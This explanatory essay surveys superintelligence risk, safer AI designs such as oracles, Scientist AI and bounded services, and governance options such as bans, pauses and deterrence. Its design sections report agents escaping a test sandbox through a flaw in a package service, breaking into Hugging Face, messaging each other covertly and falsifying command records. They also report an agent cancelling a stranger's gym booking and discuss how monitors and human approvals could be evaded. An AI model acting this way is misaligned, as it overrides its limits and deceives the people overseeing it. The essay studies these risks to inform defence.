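Yudkowsky and Soares's basic point holds at any speed, because the last step is still untested even if progress is slow. But speed affects how much people can learn before they take that step. Suppose an AI that could overpower everyone is five years of ordinary progress away, and a company finishes a new model every three months. At the ordinary pace, the company has about 20 models to study first. If its million AI researchers make the same progress in one year, it has about four, and each improves on the last by five times as much.

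MacAskill is optimistic partly because he expects a fairly mild explosion. His best guess is that full automation of AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a 10–20% probability to a much larger explosion and says this difference may explain much of his disagreement with more pessimistic people. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* estimates that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became clearly superintelligent.

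Barak also expects steady progress at several competing companies, and agrees that a single company using its best models only internally would be risky. In the discussion of Barak's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, accepts that progress will be continuous but expects it to be fast. He doubts that any AI will take over its company's data centre and get caught before another succeeds in taking over for good. If failed takeovers like this happened repeatedly, he would think people had several opportunities to learn.

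Both sides therefore have a reason to want smaller steps. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that every plan assumes lessons from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones.

### Superintelligence is not omnipotence

A superintelligence would also have limits, because some discoveries depend on earlier knowledge and on experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives the example of Archimedes, who was brilliant but couldn't have discovered relativity without later mathematics and measurements. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, after they had built the equipment. A superintelligence might reason better than any physicist and still have to wait for experiments to be run.

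Luuk models research as a search among ideas, many of which lead nowhere. An agent with intelligence β (beta) picks the best available idea with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would help, the chance that its next pick helps is

β + (1 − β) × r.

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a regular agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If 1% of ideas would help, their chances of picking a useful one are 10.9% and 90.1%, so the superintelligent agent finds the next useful idea about 8.3 times as fast. If half the ideas would help, the chances are 55% and 95%, and it is only about 1.7 times as fast. With these values of β, the speed advantage can never exceed a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

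Luuk then simulated searches among 100 real hypotheses, with useless ones mixed in. Agents could test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and a test took the same time no matter which agent chose it. The table gives the average time until an agent had made every improvement it could find.

| Kind of research | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the knowledge exists, no useless ideas added | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8× |
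| Most of the knowledge exists, three useless ideas added for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5× |
| Digital, little known at the start | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital, with compulsory approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical, with each test 100 times slower | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical, with compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

The advantage shrinks to 1.8 times when the agents already have 70% of the knowledge and few ideas are dead ends, because even a regular agent then wastes little time. When Luuk adds useless ideas, the advantage rises to 7.5 times, mainly because the regular agent slows down while the superintelligent agent takes about as long as before. In physical research, the superintelligent agent's advantage is even larger, but it needs 93 times as long as in digital research. If a digital test took a day and a physical one took 100 days, the superintelligent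 agent would finish the digital research in under two weeks and the physical research in almost three years.

Mandatory approvals in digital research slow the superintelligent agent almost fivefold, but the regular agent only 1.6-fold. The superintelligent agent spends so little time on useless tests that waiting for approval takes up most of its time. Luuk concludes that governments and companies should focus more on what AI can access and do than on how intelligent it is.

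The model helps show why a huge lead in intelligence needn't bring equally fast progress, but the ceiling of nine comes from Luuk's choice of 0.1 for the regular agent. With 0.009 instead, the ceiling is 100, and the simulated advantage in physical research rises to 55 times. Nobody has measured the right value for human researchers. The 1.8 figure is more robust, since it stays below two even against an agent that chooses almost entirely at random.

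Luuk's agents also can't shorten a test, run several at once or settle many questions with one experiment. A real superintelligence would probably try all three. Luuk replies that someone would first have to test each new method, and that running more experiments at once doesn't make any single one finish sooner. This is true of a drug trial that has to last ten years, but better instruments could greatly speed up other kinds of research, and Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out.

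The most important omission is harm that needs no new physical technology. A superintelligence could break into computer systems, move money, manipulate officials or gain access to existing weapons. Luuk accepts that purely digital attacks could be very fast, and recommends physical keys and approval by several people for the most dangerous actions. In the simulation no agent can get around an approval, but a real superintelligence might deceive the people who give it. Luuk thinks good safeguards could prevent this, since fooling one person wouldn't be enough, but grants that they would fail if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and exploit in time.

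Luuk also argues mainly against a takeover that happens within minutes to a couple of weeks. A two-year takeover would count as slow, but it would still be a catastrophe if nobody could stop it. The model doesn't include rivals either, and a 1.8-fold advantage could be decisive in a race or a war.

Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will get new technology without anyone running the experiments or building the equipment is treating it as omnipotent. The opposite mistake is to conclude that people are safe because new technology would take years, when the machine could use technology that already exists. The hypothetical company's AI researchers aren't superintelligent, but their work is mostly digital, and in Luuk's model there are few limits on the speed of digital work unless the company adds its own.

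### Benefits claimed for superintelligence alone

Even people who oppose building superintelligence agree that it could be extremely valuable. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if people could steer and control a radically smarter system, it could bring abundance and flourishing on a scale that wouldn't otherwise be possible.

Nobody has established which benefits need superintelligence. Limited systems can probably supply many of the benefits whose results people can check. Examples so far include AlphaFold's protein predictions and the solutions to famous mathematical problems. Superintelligence may not add much speed where progress has to wait for physical processes. In a post that Conitzer quotes, Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A superintelligence might pick better candidates for a ten-year trial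 than a limited system would, but it would have to wait just as long for the result.

The strongest case for superintelligence is a problem that needs an idea no person or group of limited systems could have. For example, Yudkowsky imagines a contagious virus that would reverse ageing in everyone it infected, and notes that no engineer could build one safely today because nobody has a good enough theory of how it would work. A superintelligence might have that theory. But if people couldn't understand the theory, they would have to rely on the superintelligence's judgment when deciding whether to release the virus.

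## Choosing which kinds of machine to build

Developers who don't want to depend on a machine's judgement can try to build one that lacks at least one of the five conditions for danger. They can limit its abilities, its aims or its access to the world, or make sure that somebody can stop it or correct its mistakes. Proposed designs differ in which condition they remove and in how easily someone could restore that condition.

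### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared four kinds of machine. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues a broad, long-term aim without waiting for orders. A tool has no aims and works like ordinary software. Suppose a city wants to stop its river from flooding. An oracle would describe a barrier, a genie would build one when told to, and a sovereign responsible for the city's welfare might build one without asking anybody. A tool would calculate water levels for a barrier that an engineer had designed.

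An oracle is easier to cut off from the world than a genie or a sovereign, because it only needs a channel for questions and answers. People could get some use from an oracle they didn't trust by asking for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify. A genie needs more access and has to understand what its owner means, but it could describe the result it expected before starting and work in stages so that people could stop it. A sovereign has to have the right aims from the start, but it could refuse to serve a foolish or malicious owner, while an oracle or a genie would give such an owner enormous power.

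The categories overlap, since a genie told to end poverty would need almost as much freedom as a sovereign. Bostrom also doubted that a very capable tool would be as safe as ordinary software, because a program that searches huge numbers of solutions can find ones its users never considered. In an experiment he cited, a search program had to design a circuit that produced a regular signal, and it found one that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. If a much more powerful program searched through plans of action, the plan with the best score might involve deceiving people or taking their resources.

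### Confining early systems

Chalmers proposed developing early AI systems inside a simulated world that contained no information about the real one. People could watch how the systems behaved, and would let them affect the real world only if their values seemed good. He recognised that perfectly isolated systems would be useless, because people benefit from a system only if they get information out of it. A superintelligence that learned about its observers might also talk them into releasing it. Confinement therefore suits systems that can't yet outwit the people watching them.

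Present language models already fail Chalmers's condition, since they learn from text about the real world. Confinement can also fail through a single opening. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. The environment had a service with limited internet access for installing software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the rest of the internet.

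### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another way to get superhuman abilities. Developers would build many services instead of one agent that can do everything. Each service would do a particular job, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. AI research could also work this way. Some services would suggest training methods, others would run experiments and compare the results, and people would decide what to build. AI could then speed up AI progress without any single system improving itself.

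Each service would lack most of the abilities a takeover requires, and none would need aims that lasted beyond its job. Separately trained services could also check each other's work. This approach is less convenient, because some work, such as running a business, is hard to divide into separate jobs.

The services might not stay separate. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to work alone, but they started leaving each other messages in the package service. Companies also tend to use one general model for many jobs, so a large set of services may be copies of the same model with the same faults.

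### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build powerful AI with no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this design Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events without trying to bring them about. They want to use it to help scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and eventually to help researchers build superintelligence more safely.

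Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think current models pick up unwanted goals in two ways. Models learn to imitate people, who sometimes deceive others and usually want to survive, and training then rewards the models for answers that evaluators like. Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, sets out a training method that should avoid both.

The method starts with the data. Suppose someone writes online that a new battery lasts ten years. An ordinary language model would learn to write similar sentences. For Scientist AI, developers would record only that this person made the claim on a certain date. They could record measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs as plain facts. Part of the system, called the Explainer, would then suggest statements that might account for the claim. One would always be that the claim is true, and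 another might be that the writer sells batteries.

A neural network called the Predictor would learn to estimate the probability that such a statement y is true in a context x. This estimate is written Q(y | x). Its target is the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from fixed starting assumptions and a fixed set of data. Users could therefore ask whether the battery really lasts ten years, as well as what people say about it. The answer might be a 30% chance, with a list of the intermediate statements behind the estimate.

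Developers would never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. If a forecast changed events, they could add the outcome to the data for a later training run, but they wouldn't use it to choose between versions of the Predictor. A version would therefore gain no advantage in training by manipulating people.

### How it would check an agent

In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate software compares these estimates with limits that people have set, and then allows the action, asks for human approval or blocks it.

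Bengio and colleagues express the limit for harm in log-odds. If p is the probability of harm when the action goes ahead, and q is the probability when it doesn't, the software blocks the action if

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) > α,

where α (alpha) is the limit. Suppose the patch would raise the chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 1%. The left side is then about 2.3, which means that the odds of failure are about ten times as high. With α at 1, the software would block the patch.

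Such a check could also help with everyday agents. Lu and Bengio cite an Australian man who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations in the booking system, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo this, but it couldn't. It is easy to predict that cancelling a reservation takes away someone's place, so the check could have stopped the agent in time.

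A guard can judge only the actions it sees. OpenAI's agents found a way to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio therefore suggest a separate monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so the agent gets no sign that it is being watched.

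### How strong the safety argument is

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

They group all possible Predictors by how well each one meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

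They expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan had to pass 20 checks, and a faulty Predictor independently got each one wrong 10% of the time, the plan would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of passing them all. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards this kind of coordination.

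Both numbers are guesses, and errors may share a cause. For example, a Predictor that lacked one crucial fact about a virus might get all 20 checks wrong. Bengio and colleagues' argument excludes deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, and the safety of any agent that people build around the Predictor. They also describe what the training data should look like but don't yet have a finished algorithm for producing it. Their argument is a good reason to think that a machine can predict well without having goals, but much weaker evidence that developers could soon build one as useful as today's models.

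### Answers that change what they predict

A machine without goals can still influence people through its answers. If an oracle forecasts a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers may stay calm, and the chance may really be 5%. If it forecasts 90%, they may rush to withdraw their money, which would make 90% accurate too. Since either forecast can be accurate, training for accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. An oracle with hidden aims could choose the one that suited it.

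In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking an AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or affects nothing else. That question has one answer, perhaps a 5% chance, but it could be wrong once people hear it and react. In the 2026 design, the Predictor can take the effects of its answers into account. If several answers would be accurate, the surrounding software chooses between them using rules that people have written and can inspect. The software can also withhold the answer.

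These measures do more to prevent manipulation than to keep people from trusting a machine too much. Conitzer mentions the film *Contact*, in which aliens send plans for a device and people build it without understanding the science. People might treat an oracle's plans the same way, especially if its earlier answers had all been right.

### Putting a tool in a loop

A simple program can turn a tool into an agent. It can query a Predictor for the action most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that action, describe the result and query the Predictor again. The Predictor still only answers questions, but the system as a whole pursues an aim. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a multi-step agent with two lines of code, which keep running the next step for as long as the model's output indicates that it should continue.

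AI systems already need little help from their users. Conitzer used an ordinary account to ask one to train the largest language model it could and then improve it. The system did all the work, although the new model was far less capable than the one that trained it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that people can read and restrict the code of a loop, but can't read a neural network's goals from its weights. People can also require every action to pass the Predictor's check. This helps a developer who wants a safe agent, but it doesn't protect against one who leaves out the check.

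People who compare designs often mistakenly credit a whole system with a property of one part. They can catch this error by looking for safety claims that describe the model in detail but leave out the software, permissions and people around it.

### Limits on autonomy

Other researchers accept agents but want to limit how far they can act alone. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent also writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control and that full autonomy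 has no clear benefit.

Their evidence comes from research papers, product descriptions and reasoning about each value, not from measured rates of harm. They grant that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient. But they give a good example of why human checks matter from 1980, when computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

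Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They don't expect such systems to become acceptable later, because AI that learns from human data will keep picking up human faults such as prejudice and deception. They respond to the objection that human involvement slows progress by arguing that, without it, people would have no meaningful contribution to make.

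Both definitions leave gaps. Coding agents now routinely write and run programs, so Mitchell and colleagues' limit is useful only if developers confine those programs. A ban on machines that choose their own objectives wouldn't stop a machine from doing harm while pursuing an objective that a person gave it. Adewumi and colleagues rely on human oversight to catch such cases, but leave developers to decide what oversight should involve.

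In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but only drives, and a chatbot can be general while a person supervises it. Aguirre calls systems that avoid the combination and stay under human control "Tool AI", and thinks they could provide the benefits people want. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes him calling fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

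The rule allows very capable machines, but two of the three properties may be enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, a superhuman hacking system that runs unsupervised is autonomous and intelligent but not general. A system can also be autonomous in practice if its owner approves everything it suggests.

### Why companies prefer agents

Companies have a strong reason to ignore such limits, because customers would rather have a finished program than instructions for writing one. Human approval also takes time. If an agent needs two seconds for each action and a person needs two minutes to approve it, the work takes 61 times as long as it would without approval. If an automatic guard sends only 1% of actions to a person, the average time per action rises from 2 seconds to 3.2.

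A reliable guard that needs little time or computing power could therefore make safer agents almost as attractive as unsafe ones. Without one, a company that skips the checks has an advantage that only a rule binding all competitors can remove. Chalmers saw this problem in 2010. He thought machines without goals of their own might be safer, but he expected the approach to be unstable in the long run.

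### Leaving out dangerous skills

Narrow systems such as AlphaFold are safer than general ones because they lack most of the abilities that bring power. Companies could build similar systems to design materials or forecast the weather. Unlike a general system, these can't move between fields. A narrow system is still dangerous if its one field is hacking or pathogens.

Developers can also try to keep knowledge of a dangerous field out of a general model. The Chinese company Moonshot measured how well this works when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding.

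*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model gets a program with a recently disclosed weakness, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. The new training had added 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10. The released model is still strong at programming. Kimi's launch post reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

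The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the model can still exploit most of its targets. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new hacking exercises, although neither completed the hardest one. So anyone can download a model that hacks about as well as the one that took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's earlier exercise.

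Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the frontier of hacking ability with an open model, and by that standard the cuts may have been enough. They couldn't have removed everything that helps with hacking, because finding weaknesses in software depends heavily on understanding software. They may also have come too late, since K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

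Researchers have had better results in biology and medicine by intervening earlier, during pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models pre-trained without material related to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. To catch up with an ordinary model, one of their models needed over 20 times as much medical text as it would have needed after filtering alone.

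These methods make a skill harder to restore, but not impossible. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with Evo 2, a biology model whose developers had left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Further training on those genomes improved some of the skills that could be misused. An agent with internet access might also look up information that was left out of its training.

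### A superintelligence with good values

The most ambitious design removes harmful aims and leaves the machine free to act. A superintelligence that cared about people could protect them from other machines and refuse to serve a dictator. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

Aguirre divides the problem into three parts: developers have to understand what people want, get the system to act on it reliably, and make it care about those wants rather than only act as if it does. Caring here means that people have good enough evidence about the system's aims to trust it with their lives.

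Adewumi and colleagues object that developers already try to make AI friendly. The usual method, training on human feedback, has led to flattery and to cheating for rewards. Training a model to be harmless can also conflict with training it to be helpful. These failures are a good reason not to rely on present methods, though they don't rule out finding one that works.

This design also gives up more protection than any other. People would first have to agree on whose values the machine should have, and if those values were slightly wrong, they might have no way to stop it. Aguirre would consider building something like it only after people understand AI much better, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately chose to.

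### Using a safe system to build a dangerous one

Any of the safer designs could help someone build a less safe one. An oracle can answer questions about how to train agents, and a system that is superhuman only at AI research could still produce a general successor.

Bengio and colleagues list developing superintelligence as one use of Scientist AI. They think agents would be particularly dangerous in this role, because an agent might have its own aims for its successors. Scientist AI wouldn't, and the software around its Predictor could withhold answers that made harm too likely. But anyone with a copy of the Predictor's weights could run it without that software. A safe design therefore protects much better against a machine's aims than against its owner's. Developers still have to control who gets the weights and which successors those people train.

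### Comparing the designs

| Design | Condition it removes | What people give up | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Means to act | Direct action | People may carry out plans they don't understand |
| Genie that previews its work | No chance to correct errors | Speed | People may misjudge the preview |
| Confined early system | Means to act | Most practical uses | Any useful channel may become a way out |
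| Many bounded services | Enough ability in any one system | Easy coordination of large tasks | Connected services may act as one agent |
| Scientist AI | The machine's own harmful aims | Goal-directed work | Nobody knows if it can match today's models |
| Agent with a Scientist AI guard | No opponent, no chance to correct errors | Some speed | The guard may lack facts or see false records |
| Agent that needs human approval | No chance to correct errors | A lot of speed | Approval may become a formality |
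| Aguirre's Tool AI | Ability, means or lack of correction, depending on the property left out | Fully independent general workers | Two of the three properties may be enough |
| Narrow superhuman system | Enough ability | Flexibility | Its one field may itself be dangerous |
| General model without a dangerous skill | Part of the ability | Legitimate uses of that skill | The skill may survive or return |
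| Superintelligence with good values | Harmful aims | Human control | People can't confirm its values in advance |

Combining designs helps most when they fail for different reasons. The hypothetical company could divide its million AI researchers into services that propose experiments, write code or interpret results. It could keep them off outside networks and route their messages through a channel that people can inspect. A separately trained guard would check their actions, and only people could start a training run for a successor. The company could also leave hacking material out of the AIs' training data, although the Kimi result suggests that AIs that are good at programming would still be fairly good at hacking.

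The number of copies would remain a problem. If a million copies each take one action a minute and the guard refers 1% to people, reviewers would receive 10,000 actions every minute. At two minutes per action, the company would need 20,000 reviewers working at all times. It could manage with 200 if the guard referred only one action in 10,000, but it would then have to trust the guard with almost everything. Until it has a guard that good, it could run only 10,000 copies and have the same 200 people review 1% of their actions.

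## Deciding whether and when to build superintelligence

Even with safer designs to choose from, people have to decide whether to build superintelligence and how soon. Some want to prohibit it until they know how to build it safely. Others want to approach it slowly under an international agreement, rely on rival states to hold each other back, or go ahead because delay also leads to deaths.

### Prohibition until certain conditions hold

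The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement includes no way to measure either condition.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes how governments might enforce a ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of computing operations used in a training run. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. People would keep access to present AI applications. The treaty would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.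 For example, monitoring large data centres would be much less useful if a new algorithm could train powerful models on a few hundred chips.

The best argument for a ban is that people can lift it if it proves unnecessary, but may not be able to undo a superintelligence. The main objections are that countries might cheat and that the conditions for lifting it might never be met. Nobody can fully test a superintelligence safely, so scientists would need a theory that convinces them in advance that it would be safe, and that could take decades. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest genetically engineered geniuses could help people build it safely.

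### A slowdown under agreement

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a slower route to superintelligence called Plan A. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecasters think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In their scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

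Gan (2026) summarises the terms in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and start again in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only where inspectors can check them.

In their summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centres too large to hide. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

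During the pause, people would first build systems of independently trained AIs that monitor one another. They would then train honest AI experts and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the pause could continue indefinitely if this failed.

Plan A also requires companies to publish their methods, so that nobody gains by keeping them secret. Critics object that anyone could use the published methods to improve models that people have already downloaded, and that governments couldn't make the methods secret again. Defenders reply that most algorithmic improvements are useful only with enormous amounts of computing power, which the agreement controls.

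The forecasters give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

### Deterrence between states

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Plan A includes a related threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

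Deterrence doesn't require rivals to trust each other, and states already have many of the necessary weapons. But it works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and roughly agree on what counts as dangerous. A software intelligence explosion would be harder to detect than a nuclear strike, because it could happen inside existing data centres within months. A state that misread its rival's progress could start a war over an ordinary training run, and one that noticed a dangerous project too late could not stop it.

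### Going ahead

People who want to go ahead point out that more people will die if superintelligence is delayed. Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could eventually prevent half of them, each year of delay would mean 31 million more deaths. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

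The other argument is that if one country stops, a worse one may take the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, also reject Plan A's premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered that people can enjoy the growth and abundance only if they avoid the risks.

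The strength of these arguments depends on whether limited systems could supply the same cures and on how much of a lead the country has to lose. Neither shows that going faster is safe. Amodei accepts both arguments but still wants to slow down.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of each step

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in separating two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of using a system of a given capability. It accumulates over time, because each month of use gives the system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

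A pause therefore adds state hazard, and lowers the total danger only if people use the time well. Suppose a company is three steps from superintelligence and each step has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it takes the steps without pausing, the total chance is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. The table shows what happens if it first pauses for a year.

| What happens during the year | Danger of the present system | Danger of each later step | Total chance of catastrophe |
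|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 10% | 27% |
| Research halves the danger of each step | 0.5% a month | 5% | 19% |
| Research achieves nothing | 0.5% a month | 10% | 31% |
| Research halves the danger of each step, but the present system is already very dangerous | 3% a month | 5% | 41% |

In the second row, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.995¹² × 0.95³, or about 81%. The last row shows that even successful research may not justify a pause if people have to spend it alongside a very dangerous machine. They would do better to switch the machine off while they worked. (The example leaves out that research would also gradually make the present system safer.)

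Gan's model has a general rule for this. If a company later resumes exactly the path it would have followed, an extra month of waiting lowers the total danger when

m × A > w,

where A is all the danger still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the present system for that month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance of catastrophe is a hazard of about 1.39.

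The model's scenario runs from the Automated Coder to Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start, a month of research removes 8.3% of later danger (m = 0.086), so waiting a month avoids 0.086 × 1.39 = 0.12 of hazard and adds only 0.002. By month 15.9, waiting no longer helps, because the present system is too dangerous and too little danger lies ahead.

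These numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Gan also chose m so that a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40%, so the 40% isn't evidence that safety research works. The date when waiting stops helping depends less on how pessimistic one is. If every danger in the scenario were a tenth as large, A and w would shrink by the same factor and the date would stay the same. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could therefore agree with a pessimist about when a pause reduces danger, but would be less willing to make sacrifices for one.

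The hypothetical company with a million AI researchers can use the same rule. Suppose the danger still ahead is a 50% chance of catastrophe, or a hazard of 0.69. If the company keeps the AIs isolated and they pose a danger of 0.1% a month, a pause is worthwhile even if a month of research removes only 0.15% of the later danger. If the AIs roam the internet and pose a danger of 3% a month, a month of research has to remove more than 4% of the later danger to justify a pause. The company should therefore isolate the AIs before it pauses, and put many of them to work on safety.

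### When in the process to pause

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the beginning, because whatever people learn then protects them at every later step. If a company spends the first year on safety and moves its research computing power to safety work too, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

Bostrom recommends almost the opposite, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it to full use. Under Plan A, developers would also wait until AI matches top human experts.

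They differ mainly over whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. When Gan assumes that half of early knowledge becomes useless and that safety research grows three times as productive as AI improves, the best start moves to month 9.2. Amodei similarly thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of models that weak was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks present models are good enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

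But planning to pause late is risky. In Gan's scenario, AI passes through the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs. A company that misjudged how far along it was by a few months would miss its chance to pause.

A pause can help even when nobody learns anything from it. If chips keep accumulating during a one-year pause at the start, the company resumes with more computing power and spends less time at each dangerous level. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. But Gan assumes that taking a step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, the extra chips could make the pause raise the chance of catastrophe instead.

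The most common mistake in deciding when to build superintelligence is to treat delay as valuable in itself. A proposal for a pause makes this mistake if it specifies how long the pause will last but not what people will learn during it or how they will keep existing machines under control. Supporters of going ahead make the opposite mistake when they count the deaths that delay would cause but ignore the danger that research during that time might remove.

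### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Amodei changed his mind about pacing in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could misbehave together. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In November he proposed laws, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

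In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also counts OpenAI among the companies that want to pace development.

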